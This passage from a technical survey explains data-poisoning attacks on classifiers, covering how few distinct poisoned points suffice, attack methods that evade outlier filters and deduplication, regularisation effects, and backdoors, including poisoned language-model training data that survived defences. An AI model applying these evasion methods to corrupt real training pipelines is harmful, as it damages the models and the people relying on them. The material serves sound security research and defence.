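Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker never needs more points when clustering them than when spreading them out, provided that the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex. (A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.) If some set of $m$ feasible points makes training produce a model $w$, then copies of two points, one per class, produce the same model, with at most $m$ copies in total.

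The proof starts from the zero-gradient condition. Let $S$ be the sum of the poisoned points' gradients at $w$. The clean data and the regulariser determine $S$, so any other feasible points whose gradients at $w$ add up to $S$ also produce $w$. The proof uses a regulariser whose weight does not depend on the number of points. The goal is to obtain $S$ from as few different points as possible.

Now consider the set of scaled feasible gradients,

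$$\mathcal G=\{\alpha\,g(x,y)\;:\;0\le\alpha\le1,\ (x,y)\text{ feasible}\},$$

where $g(x,y)$ is a point's gradient at $w$. Scaling a gradient by $\alpha=\tfrac12$ corresponds to using half as many copies of the point. The average poisoned gradient, $S/m$, is a weighted average of members of $\mathcal G$. Suppose that we can also write it using only $q$ members:

$$\frac Sm=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\gamma_i\,\alpha_i\,g(x_i,y_i),\qquad \gamma_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\gamma_i=1 .$$

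Then $m\gamma_i\alpha_i$ copies of each point $(x_i,y_i)$ together have the total gradient $S$. The total number of copies is at most $m$ because no $\alpha_i$ is larger than 1.

A set's Carathéodory number is the smallest $q$ such that every weighted average of the set's members can be written as a weighted average of at most $q$ of them. For an arbitrary set it can be as high as the number of dimensions plus one, which would be 5,117 for the Enron emails, which have 5,116 features. But if the set is a union of $q$ convex pieces, its Carathéodory number is at most $q$, because we can replace the members from each piece with their weighted average, which lies in the same piece. We still need to show that each class contributes one convex piece.

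This is easy to show for the hinge loss. A positive point with margin below 1 has gradient $-x$, and one with margin above 1 has gradient zero. The positive piece of $\mathcal G$ therefore consists of the vectors $-\alpha x$ for feasible $x$ with $w^\top x\le1$. Keeping only the part of a convex set on one side of a plane leaves a convex set, and so does adding all scaled-down copies of its points. The same argument applies to the negative class.

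Under the logistic loss, the gradient also depends on how well the model fits the point, so simply averaging two points would give the wrong result. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the steepness of the loss at two points of the same class, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have weights $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The point that replaces them is

$$\tilde x=\frac{\gamma s_1x_1+(1-\gamma)s_2x_2}{\gamma s_1+(1-\gamma)s_2}.$$

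The point $\tilde x$ lies between the two originals, so it is feasible, and its gradient points in the required direction. For every original point, the attacker needs $\big(\gamma s_1+(1-\gamma)s_2\big)/\tilde s$ copies of $\tilde x$, where $\tilde s$ is the steepness at $\tilde x$. This number must not exceed 1.

It never does if the logarithm of the steepness is a concave function of the margin, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Koh and colleagues state this condition in terms of derivatives, requiring that the ratio of the loss's second derivative to its steepness not increase as the margin falls. The logistic loss satisfies the condition, as does the exponential loss, for which the ratio is always 1.

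In the running example with the logistic loss, an attacker adds ten poisoned points at $x=20$ and twenty at $x=50$, all labeled $-1$. Training then gives a weight of about $-0.0073$. The formula replaces the 30 points with 29.9 copies of a single point at $x\approx39.2$, which produce the same weight. One distinct point is enough here because all the poison has the same label. The theorem allows fractional copies, but an attacker has to round them, which leaves a small gap between the theorem and practice.

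The distance, slab, loss and SVD filters all have a convex feasible set for each class. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but a point passes it anyway if the attacker adds enough copies. The theorem also assumes a fixed feasible set, whereas real filters adjust to the poison. Replacing scattered points with two clusters would therefore change the filters' limits, though Koh and colleagues expect the change to favour the attacker, for the same reasons that clustering works.

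An attack on an SVM with $k$ classes needs at most $k(k-1)$ different points. The usual multi-class hinge loss compares the score of a point's own class with that of the highest-scoring other class. Each ordered pair of these classes gives one convex piece, and there are $k(k-1)$ such pairs. The bound is 2 for two classes, as before, and 90 for the ten MNIST digits.

### Few different points, many copies

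The theorem limits the number of different points, but the lower bounds of the previous section still apply to the total. With $|x|\le1$ in the running example, the attacker still needs 1,001 points, though all of them can be copies of one. In the Enron experiments, 3% means 124 poisoned emails, however few of them are different.

Koh and colleagues say that if a builder deletes duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that the copies all differ but stay close together.

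Their attacks on text already do something similar. Word counts must be whole numbers, so the feasible set is not convex, but the two ideal points usually have fractional counts. The attack rounds each count up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average the same. A count of 0.3, for example, becomes 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. With thousands of features, rounding the same point repeatedly gives emails that may be far apart. To restore some clustering, the attack includes each rounded email two or three times. The 124 poisoned emails can therefore include up to 62 different ones, rather than two. A builder who kept only one copy of each email would remove at least half of this poison, but this defence was not among the five they tested.

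Rounding also pushes emails away from their class centre. A count of 0.01 has a square of 0.0001, but after rounding its average square is 0.01, a hundred times as large. Over thousands of features, the increase can push an email past the distance filter's cut-off. The attack therefore limits the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count $x$ between the whole numbers $j$ and $j+1$, the expected square is $(2j+1)x-j(j+1)$. This is linear between whole numbers, so standard linear-program solvers can handle it. Accounting for rounding this way raised the error on Enron by a few percentage points.

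### Three ways to find the points

The influence attack is a version of the step-by-step search that Biggio and colleagues used, with two points to move. After each step, it moves any point that has left the feasible set back to the nearest feasible position. The direction of each step comes from

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial\tilde x}=-\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat w;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial w\,\partial\tilde x}.$$

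The rightmost factor is how much the point's gradient changes when the point moves. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts this into a change in the trained weights. Multiplying by the average test gradient, $g_{\text{test}}$, then gives the change in the test loss. The calculation with $H$ takes a lot of computing, and the search can get stuck where no small step helps.

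The KKT attack avoids this search. (The name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a general form of the zero-gradient condition.) Like Lu and colleagues' Gradient Canceling, it fixes a target $w$ and makes the total gradient there as small as possible, but it has to place only one positive point $x_+$ and one negative point $x_-$:

$$\min\;\big\lVert\,\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w)-\varepsilon_+x_++\varepsilon_-x_-+\lambda w\,\big\rVert^2 ,\qquad \varepsilon_++\varepsilon_-=\varepsilon .$$

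Both points must be feasible and have a margin of at most 1 under the target, so that their hinge gradients don't vanish. For a fixed split between $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$, this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly, so the attack tries seven splits and keeps the best.

Knowing the target also helps the attacker get past the loss filter. The filter's limits depend on the trained model, which the attacker would otherwise have to predict. If the attack works, that model will be close to the target, so the attacker can require the poisoned points to have a low loss under the target.

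Koh and colleagues make their target models much as Suya and colleagues do, by training on the clean data plus copies of label-flipped examples, but they take those examples from the test set. Varying the number of copies and the selection threshold gave them 48 usable targets for Enron. Aiming for a very damaging target that the attack could not reach sometimes did more harm than reaching a milder one.

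The min-max attack improves on an earlier one by Steinhardt and colleagues. The original attack replaces the test loss with the training loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the attacker maximises the same quantity that training minimises. The attacker can then alternate between finding the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model and updating the model to include that point. However, a small amount of poison may have a high loss because the model never fits it. Such points do little damage, and the loss filter catches them. On Enron, the original attack reached an error of only 10.0% against that filter, even with the improved handling of word counts.

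The improved version of min-max accepts only points whose loss under a target model is at most 0.25. Like the attack by Suya and colleagues, it adds points that the current model fits badly and the target fits well. Unlike the influence and KKT attacks, min-max also chooses the label of each point as it goes, so it works with many classes. On the ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the distance filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter. Min-max can only carry out indiscriminate attacks, because it uses the training loss as a stand-in for the test loss.

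### Results against the five filters

Koh and colleagues trained SVMs and gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. They tested each filter separately against the same poisoned points and judged each attack by its result against the most effective filter. The next table compares the three attacks at a poisoning fraction of 3%, with limits computed once from the clean data. IMDB is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

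| Attack | Error on Enron | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The KKT attack was over 600 times as fast as the influence attack, although only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The time for min-max covers only its first target, which already gave an error of 23.0%.

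The damage varied much more between data sets than between attacks.

| Data set | Clean points | Features | Poisoned points | Error before | Highest error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 124 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 750 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 54 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 13,007 | 784 | 390 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

On Enron, poisoning even 1% of the data, or 41 emails, raised the error to 13%. The figures for Dogfish and MNIST 1–7 come from the influence attack alone, which was the weakest of the three on Enron, so a better attack might do more harm. There is little room for improvement on MNIST 1–7, however, because Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved that no attack of this size can do much damage there if the builder uses both the distance and slab filters.

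Of the five filters, the distance filter was essential, because without it the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every data set. On Dogfish with 1% poison, for example, the influence attack reached 8% error without it and 5% with it. The loss filter lowered the error by a few points on Enron, mainly because random rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email a high loss. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters made no difference to the attacks' success.

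Koh and colleagues also ran an older form of the influence attack to see how much their improvements mattered. The older attack optimises each poisoned point separately. Its points satisfy the distance and slab limits but end up far apart. On Enron it never raised the error above about 10%, less than half of what the clustered attack achieved. Clustering probably explains most of the difference, although the older attack also lacked the improved rounding and a smoothed hinge loss.

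Full knowledge of the test data helped the attacker, but less knowledge did not make the attacks harmless. When the attacker optimised the poison against the clean training data instead, the error on Enron fell from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack, from 22.6% to 16.5% for KKT and from 23.7% to 19.0% for min-max. The attacks were more sensitive to wrong assumptions about training. They still worked against four of the filters when the builder used the logistic loss or made only a single pass over the data, but the loss filter then caught much of the poison. An attacker who is unsure how the builder trains should therefore choose points with a lower loss than the filter seems to require. (The effect of changing the regulariser is a subject for the next section.)

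### Why flipping labels alone did worse

A label-flipping attacker cannot fully use either of the two ideas, since the features must come from existing examples. Koh and colleagues tested a label-flipping attack that uses examples with a high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the poisoned one. They gave the attacker an advantage by allowing it to flip test examples and by using only the distance filter. With 3% poison, this attack raised the error on Enron by only about 2 percentage points, while their own attacks raised it by 15 to 20.

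The two-point theorem helps to explain the gap. An attacker who controls the features can put every poisoned point at the most damaging place in the feasible set, which is often at its edge. An attacker who can only flip labels has to use real examples, which rarely lie there. This attacker also can't merge two examples into a better point, because the average of two real emails is usually not another real email. The filter narrows the choice further, because a flipped example has to lie close enough to the centre of its new class. In the running example, 30 flipped copies of clean points have a pull of only 30 against 1,000. They would also be the most unusual points in their new class, so the distance filter would remove most of them.

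### Later attacks designed to avoid detection

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who maximises a weighted difference between the model's error and a penalty for points that look unusual and so risk detection. For a single poisoned point, the penalty is proportional to $(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$, where $r$ is the distance of the point's response from the clean regression line and $\sigma$ is the typical distance for clean points. The penalty is zero when $r=\sigma$ and grows steeply as $r$ increases beyond that. The attack produces obvious outliers when all the weight is on the error, and the poisoned points move in among the clean data as weight shifts to the penalty.

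Each such point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that using more points to avoid detection is often worthwhile. Industrial training data may come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw, so compromising more of them takes little extra effort. A builder who detects the attack, however, may discard the whole data set.

They tested the attack on four data sets, including loan interest rates and house prices, without telling the attacker which defence the builder used. When the attack put nearly all its weight on stealth, most of the defences made the model worse than having no defence. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and keeps only the points with the smallest loss. If there is enough poison, the fitted line moves towards the poisoned points and TRIM discards clean points instead, as the loss filter did in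 the running example. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the training set, a poisoning fraction of about 32%, even though it was given the number of poisoned points.

They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and rejects points that lie too far outside it. It did better than most of the other defences when poisoned points made up more than 20% to 30% of the training set. But the attack was not designed to evade BayesClean, so these tests do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

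Poison that resembles clean data has also passed filters in more complex systems. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a targeted attack on malware detectors whose poisoned files are valid Windows programs with ordinary-looking features. The attack's average success rate stayed between 82% and 87% under the defences tested, including filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, the same proportion as in the Enron experiments. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned training data for language models that survived 11 defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. They recommend that builders also inspect the trained model, because defenders could not filter out the poison even when they knew exactly how the attacker had made it.

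## What regularisation does to the number of points needed

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, which limits how far any one point can move the model. Unlike a filter, it leaves the training set unchanged. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) found that regularisation reduces the damage from poisoning considerably when the builder sets its strength well. Koh and colleagues, however, warn that increasing it can make a model easier to poison. Differences between the experiments explain part of this disagreement, and the rest comes from the penalty itself, which hinders some attacks and helps others.

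### Long targets cost more, then become impossible

Suppose the builder minimises the average logistic loss over all $n+m$ training points plus $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. Then $\lambda(1+\varepsilon)$ replaces $\lambda$ in the zero-gradient condition:

$$g+\varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}}+(1+\varepsilon)\,\lambda w=0 .$$

Now take the inner product with the target $w$, as in the derivation of the unregularised threshold. A poisoned point still contributes at least $-0.278$, so the attacker needs

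$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\langle w,g\rangle+\lambda\|w\|^2}{0.278-\lambda\|w\|^2}.$$

The penalty in this formula increases the amount that the poison has to cancel. It also reduces how much each poisoned point cancels on balance, because the total effect of a penalty added to the average loss grows in proportion to the number of points. Once $\lambda\|w\|^2$ reaches 0.278, each new point adds at least as much penalty as it can cancel, so no amount of poison produces the target, even if the training set is made entirely of poison.

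These are the numbers of points needed in the running example, with no limit on where they lie.

| Target $w$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 2,626 | 4,657 | 11,866 | impossible |
| $-0.1$ | 189 | 193 | 198 | 202 |
| $-0.001$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three targets misclassify every clean point, so the penalty keeps the model from being confident in its errors but does not prevent them. A single poisoned point beyond a distance of 1,000 still flips the classifier, however large $\lambda$ is.

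Under the hinge loss, the constant 0.278 becomes 1. Reaching the target $-1$ takes 1,223 points at $\lambda=0.1$. No training set can produce weights longer than $1/\sqrt\lambda$.

The same two effects appear in the lower bound from Suya and colleagues, which compares the target $w^*$ with another model $v$. The penalty adds $n\lambda D$ to the bound's numerator and subtracts $\lambda D$ from its denominator, where $D=\tfrac12\|w^*\|^2-\tfrac12\|v\|^2$.

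If the target is longer than $v$, $D$ is positive and both terms raise the bound. In the running example with the hinge loss, $\lambda=0.1$ and $v=0$, the bound rises from 1,000 to 1,106, and moving $v$ towards the target raises it to the 1,223 found above. If the target is shorter than $v$, both terms lower the bound, because the penalty favours the attacker's model over the alternative.

Lu and colleagues proved that least squares with a free response still has no threshold. At $\lambda=0.1$, an attacker with one point at $x=1$ only has to lower that point's response from $-2001$ to $-2101.1$ to produce $w=-1$.

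Regularisation does limit the attacker when responses have a fixed range. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) considers responses between 0 and 1. It bounds the length of the coefficient vector by $\sqrt\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ times the length of the vector of centred responses, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the clean data's matrix $X^\top X$. (This factor is valid if $\mu\ge\lambda$. Otherwise the factor can be as large as $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, which also shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.)

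### Adding the penalty to a sum or to an average

Koh and colleagues and Suya and colleagues both add the penalty to the average loss. Other learners add it to the sum of the losses, where its size stays fixed while points accumulate, so the poison dilutes it. If the penalty on the sum is $\frac{n\lambda}2\|w\|^2$, with $n$ the number of clean points, the threshold becomes

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\langle w,g\rangle+\lambda\|w\|^2}{0.278}.$$

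With a sum, the target $w=-1$ takes 2,985 points at $\lambda=0.1$ and 3,703 at $\lambda=0.3$, where it was impossible with an average. Liu and Zhu used a sum in their work on machine teaching, so they could give a finite number of examples for every target.

The choice also affects how the number of poisoned points needed changes as the clean data grow, most clearly in directions that the clean data leave unused. In the version of the running example with a second feature that is zero in every clean point, only the penalty holds that feature's weight down. The attacker tries to give the feature a weight of 1 by adding copies of a point whose second feature is 1, with label $+1$. With the average logistic loss, regularisation is a strong defence here, raising the number of copies needed from 1 at $\lambda=0.0001$ to 4 at $0.001$, 39 at $0.01$ and 592 at $0.1$.

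Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives a similar result for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training points and serves in that work as a model of very wide neural networks. If $m$ identical poisoned points have label $y$, they change the prediction on an input with the trigger by

$$\frac{k_0\,m\,y}{n\lambda+k_\zeta\,m},$$

where $k_0$ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poisoned point, $k_\zeta$ is the poisoned point's similarity to itself, and $n$ counts all training points. The formula assumes that the clean points have a negligible influence on this prediction. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off, reaching half its maximum at $m=n\lambda/k_\zeta$. With $k_\zeta=1$ and 1,000 training points, that takes 1 copy at $\lambda=0.001$ and 100 at $\lambda=0.1$.

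If the builder collects ten times as much data and keeps $\lambda$ the same, the attacker needs ten times as many copies. If the builder instead keeps $n\lambda$ the same, which is the penalty when the loss is summed over points, the number of copies does not change. The same backdoor can therefore require a fixed fraction of the data or a fixed number of points, depending on a convention that papers often give only in a formula.

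*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the one-poison paper, uses a sum in its one-point theorem, and a small $C$ means strong regularisation. The required length of the poisoned point depends on $C$ only through the term $4/C$. With 1,000 clean points of length at most 1 and an alignment bound of 0.1, strengthening the regularisation from $C=1$ to $C=0.0001$ raises the required length from about 100 to about 162.

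This is a small increase for a 10,000-fold change in the penalty, from $\lambda=0.001$ to $\lambda=10$ on the average scale, where $\lambda=1/(nC)$. At $\lambda=10$, training on the clean data alone gives no clean point a margin above 0.1. At the more ordinary value $\lambda=0.1$, the required length is about 101, barely more than with almost no penalty. The combined pull of the clean points is a much bigger obstacle than the penalty. If the clean data leave the poisoned direction unused, the required length is $1/\sqrt C$, which rises from 1 to 100 over the same range, but in every case the attacker needs only one point.

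### When the penalty does part of the attacker's work

Regularisation can also reduce the number of points needed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clean points have label times features equal to $(1,0)$ and the other 100 have $(-0.5,\,1)$. To classify those 100 correctly, the model needs a second weight more than half as large as the first. An attacker can push the second weight down with points whose label times features is $(0,-1)$, and the regularisation penalty pushes it down too.

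With the hinge loss and no penalty, the attacker needs 101 poisoned points to make the model misclassify all 100 target points. This falls to 74 at $\lambda=0.05$ and 48 at $\lambda=0.1$. Above $\lambda=0.2$ the attacker needs none, because the model already misclassifies the target points. Below 0.2, the model is perfectly accurate on clean data, so testing on clean data alone would not show how few poisoned points it takes to ruin that accuracy.

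Koh and colleagues found something similar on the Enron emails. They prepared their three attacks for an SVM with $\lambda=0.09$, then kept the poisoned points the same while varying the builder's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. Over that range, the maximum possible length of the weight vector falls from 10.5 to 1.05.

Against the distance filter, the error generally rose with $\lambda$. This filter depends only on where the points lie, so it removed the same points each time, and the change in error came entirely from training. Weaker regularisation reduced the error from some attacks more than others. At $\lambda=0.009$, the min-max attack still caused an error of 22%, but the influence attack caused less than 10%, down from at least 18% at the $\lambda$ it was designed for.

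The loss filter complicates the result because it can become more effective as $\lambda$ increases. A more strongly regularised model gives a high loss to some of the poisoned points that passed the filter at $\lambda=0.09$. Unlike the other attacks, the min-max attack at first did more damage as $\lambda$ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect its stricter limit on the loss of each poisoned point left it more room for error. The KKT attack sets its limit from the losses under the target model, and the influence attack relies on clustering alone to pass the filter.

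Stronger regularisation did not weaken the attacks, so Koh and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not exploit overfitting. They suggest that a strongly regularised model has difficulty fitting both the clean and the poisoned points, and that it makes more test errors when it fits the clean points poorly. They advise attackers to prepare for weaker regularisation than they expect, and say that model builders might want to regularise less than they otherwise would.

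The results above $\lambda=0.09$ support this better than those below. The influence attack may have done badly at 0.009 partly because its points were designed for a different model, and an attacker who knew the true $\lambda$ might have done better. Above 0.09 the same mismatch should have hindered the attacker, yet the error rose. Some of that rise could be underfitting, which increases the error even without poison, as it does in the two-feature example when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

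Regularisation can help backdoor attacks in a different way. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses ridge regression on random inputs, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$, where the clean labels are unrelated to the features. The attacker adds a trigger to some points labelled $-1$ and changes their labels to $+1$. The scores of new inputs with the trigger then follow a normal distribution, and the attack succeeds on those that score above zero.

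The penalty always reduces the weight in the trigger's direction. But it also reduces the spread of the scores, and if the spread shrinks by a larger proportion than the average, more of the scores end up above zero. This can happen because ridge regression shrinks weights least in the directions where the data vary most, and the poison adds variation in the trigger's direction. Granziol and Flynn found no consistent effect of $\lambda$ across settings. But when they poisoned about 1% of the data and used a ratio of features to points similar to that of MNIST, stronger regularisation tended to make the backdoor more reliable. They found the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This is consistent with Granziol's formula, which gives the size of the change in the prediction, not how often the change is enough.

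### Experiments in which regularisation reduced the damage

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same models. They trained SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. The attacker knew each model exactly, including its regularisation. For every type of model, the weakly regularised version was more vulnerable, and the difference was statistically significant at 5% poison. On a face-recognition task with 300 training images, the difference was significant for every type except logistic regression ($p=0.10$).

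They explain this by the size of a gradient, which measures how much the attacker's objective changes when a poisoned point moves. For an SVM, this gradient is proportional to the coefficient that training assigns to the poisoned point, and weak regularisation allows larger coefficients. Attacks on weakly regularised models therefore needed only slight changes to the images, while attacks on strongly regularised ones needed visible changes. This does not fully explain the effect on accuracy, because stronger regularisation also limits the coefficients of clean points. In the running example, the two reductions balance exactly, so the point at which the classifier flips does not change.

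Demontis and colleagues also caution against comparing complexity between different kinds of model. Random forests withstood the poisoned points well, as did neural networks when the attacker had prepared the points on strongly regularised linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd points without changing their predictions for the rest. Koh and colleagues give a similar explanation of why too much regularisation hurts.

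Both of these groups fixed the penalty $\lambda$ without regard to the poison. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this overstates the attacker's power against regularised models, because a builder who tunes $\lambda$ will choose a different value when the data contain poison. They apply this criticism to Xiao and colleagues (2015), who found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable.

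In a small demonstration in their 2023 paper, one poisoned point alongside 32 clean ones moved the decision boundary of an unregularised logistic regression a long way, but hardly moved that of a regularised one. The main experiments used three tasks with two classes each: handwritten 0s and 8s, trousers and pullovers, and photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 of the 5,000 points in each training set, which is 35%, or about 54 poisoned points for every 100 remaining clean ones.

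The builder also had 500 or 1,000 trusted points and chose the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest loss on them. The attacker knew these points and the tuning procedure, and chose poison that would maximise the loss on the same trusted points. In the notation of the paper, slightly shortened, this is

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{\text{poison}}\;L_{\text{trusted}}(\hat w),$$

where $\hat w$ is the model that training on the poisoned data produces. The attacker can therefore distort the choice of $\lambda$ as well as the weights, but cannot alter the trusted points themselves.

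Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty for logistic regression.

| Penalty | Without poison | As poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | low error | error rises sharply |
| Tuned once on clean data, then fixed | low error | error rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very high value | higher error, especially on the photographs | error rises moderately |
| Tuned on trusted data after poisoning | low error | error rises moderately |

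The regularisation strength tuned on trusted data increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights protected the model about as much as the usual squared penalty. Regularisation helped small neural networks more than logistic regression, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute to the greater freedom a flexible model gives the attacker.

The builder needs trusted data because ordinary cross-validation repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. If the data are poisoned, both parts contain poison, and the builder tests partly on the attacker's labels. But a larger trusted set did not always help, because it also gave the attacker more information. When $\lambda$ was tuned, a smaller trusted set gave lower error on the digits and the clothing, while a larger one gave lower error on the photographs.

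Tuning on trusted data can show the builder whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty. In these experiments it led the builder to strengthen the penalty. In the two-feature example with 60 poisoned points, it would lead the builder to weaken it, because the model classifies every clean point correctly at $\lambda=0$ and gets 100 wrong at $\lambda=0.1$.

### Why the experiments disagree

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their results are not directly comparable with those on Enron because the threat models differ. The main differences are these:

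| | Enron emails | Handwritten 8s and 9s | Three tasks with trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge of $\lambda$ | assumes 0.09 throughout | exact | knows how the builder tunes it |
| How the builder sets $\lambda$ | range of fixed values | two fixed values per model | fixed, or tuned on trusted data |
| Outlier filter | yes | no | no |
| Largest poisoned share of training set | 2.9% | 20% | 35% |
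| Effect of a stronger penalty | usually more error | less error | less error, at some cost on clean data if fixed too high |

The range of penalties tested may matter as much as anything in the table. Demontis and colleagues compared SVMs with almost no penalty and with a moderate one ($\lambda$ of about 0.00002 and 0.2, converted to the average scale), while Koh and colleagues tested penalties from weak to very strong (0.009 to 0.9). Both results would follow if an intermediate value were best. The conversion is rough because the effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the features. If the builder doubles every feature, $\lambda$ has to be four times as large to have the same effect.

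No experiment has varied the penalty while holding everything else in the table constant. A fair test on Enron would let the attacker choose new poisoned points for each $\lambda$ and would measure the damage relative to the clean model's error at that $\lambda$.

Granziol (2026) penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the weights, so that small changes to an image, such as adding a trigger, affect the prediction less. For linear regression this is equivalent to increasing $\lambda$. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, a stronger penalty forced the attacker to poison a larger fraction of the images for the backdoor to work. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images did not stop the attack on its own, but combined with the penalty it raised the required fraction considerably.

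Every increase in this penalty also lowered accuracy on clean test images. Granziol proves that this drop is unavoidable for kernel regression, because the penalty reduces the model's capacity to fit any data, clean or poisoned. Training for 450 passes over the data instead of 90 recovered some of the lost fit to the training set, but also made the poison more effective.

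## Counts for neural networks and language models

We can often calculate how many poisoned points an attacker needs against a linear model without training anything. We can use similar equations to identify when an attack on a deep network must fail, but we have to train the network to find out whether an attack succeeds.

### What carries over from linear models

The last layer of a typical neural network is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute from the raw image or text. Lu and colleagues (2023) use this to extend the reachability threshold to networks. At the target weights, the last layer's gradients must cancel as they do in a linear model, so the same inner product gives the minimum poisoning fraction.

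An attacker who exceeds that minimum may still fail. The gradients of all the earlier layers have to cancel too, and the attacker chooses only the input, not the features the network computes from it. Even if every gradient cancels, training may end at weights other than the ones the attacker wants, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

The attacker may also need more distinct points than in a two-class linear model, where two are enough. Each poisoned point adds a rank-one matrix to the last layer's gradient, so the attacker needs at least as many distinct points as the rank of the clean gradient. With ten classes, this rank can be as high as nine.

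### General damage to image classifiers

Crude attacks barely reduce the accuracy of deep networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added mislabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set at a poisoning fraction of 3%. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Two smaller networks that read handwritten digits lost at most 0.1 points, even with as many mislabelled images as clean ones. Some earlier attacks had looked stronger because researchers tested them on small training sets. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the fraction at 3%, two of those attacks did less damage.

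Their own attack treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the builder responds by training. A second network turns clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels. At each step, the attack estimates how a change in the poisoned images would affect the classifier's weights, then adjusts the second network to increase the classifier's error on held-out data. The attack produces thousands of poisoned images at once, whereas most earlier attacks built them one at a time. With 1,050 poisoned images and 35,000 clean ones, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41%.

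Gradient Canceling, the 2023 attack, adjusts the poisoned images to cancel the gradient at fixed target weights, so it does not have to predict how training will respond. For deep networks, Lu and colleagues create the target by overwriting the weights of a trained classifier, and they limit how far the weights may move.

The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy, in percentage points. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

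| Poisoning fraction | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2022 attack | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling | ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, 2022 attack | ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 16.1 |
| 100% | 17.2 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| Two-class threshold (129% and 108%) | – | 20.0 | – | 22.8 |
| Weights overwritten with the target | – | 21.7 | – | 24.8 |

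The thresholds of 1.29 and 1.08 come from the two-class formula, which is only a rule of thumb here. The proved minimum is about 0.33 for the CIFAR-10 target and 0.10 for the TinyImageNet target. At 3% poisoning, therefore, the attack could not reach either target, but it still did more than half as much damage as overwriting the weights. At 10% on TinyImageNet, the amount of poison was just above the proved minimum, but the damage was still almost 9 points less than the target's.

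Additional poison brought diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, increasing the poison from 3% to 100% took 33 times as many poisoned images but added less than 5 points to the damage from Gradient Canceling. In a test on handwritten digits at 3% poison, letting the attacker replace clean images instead of adding to them increased the damage by at most 0.25 points.

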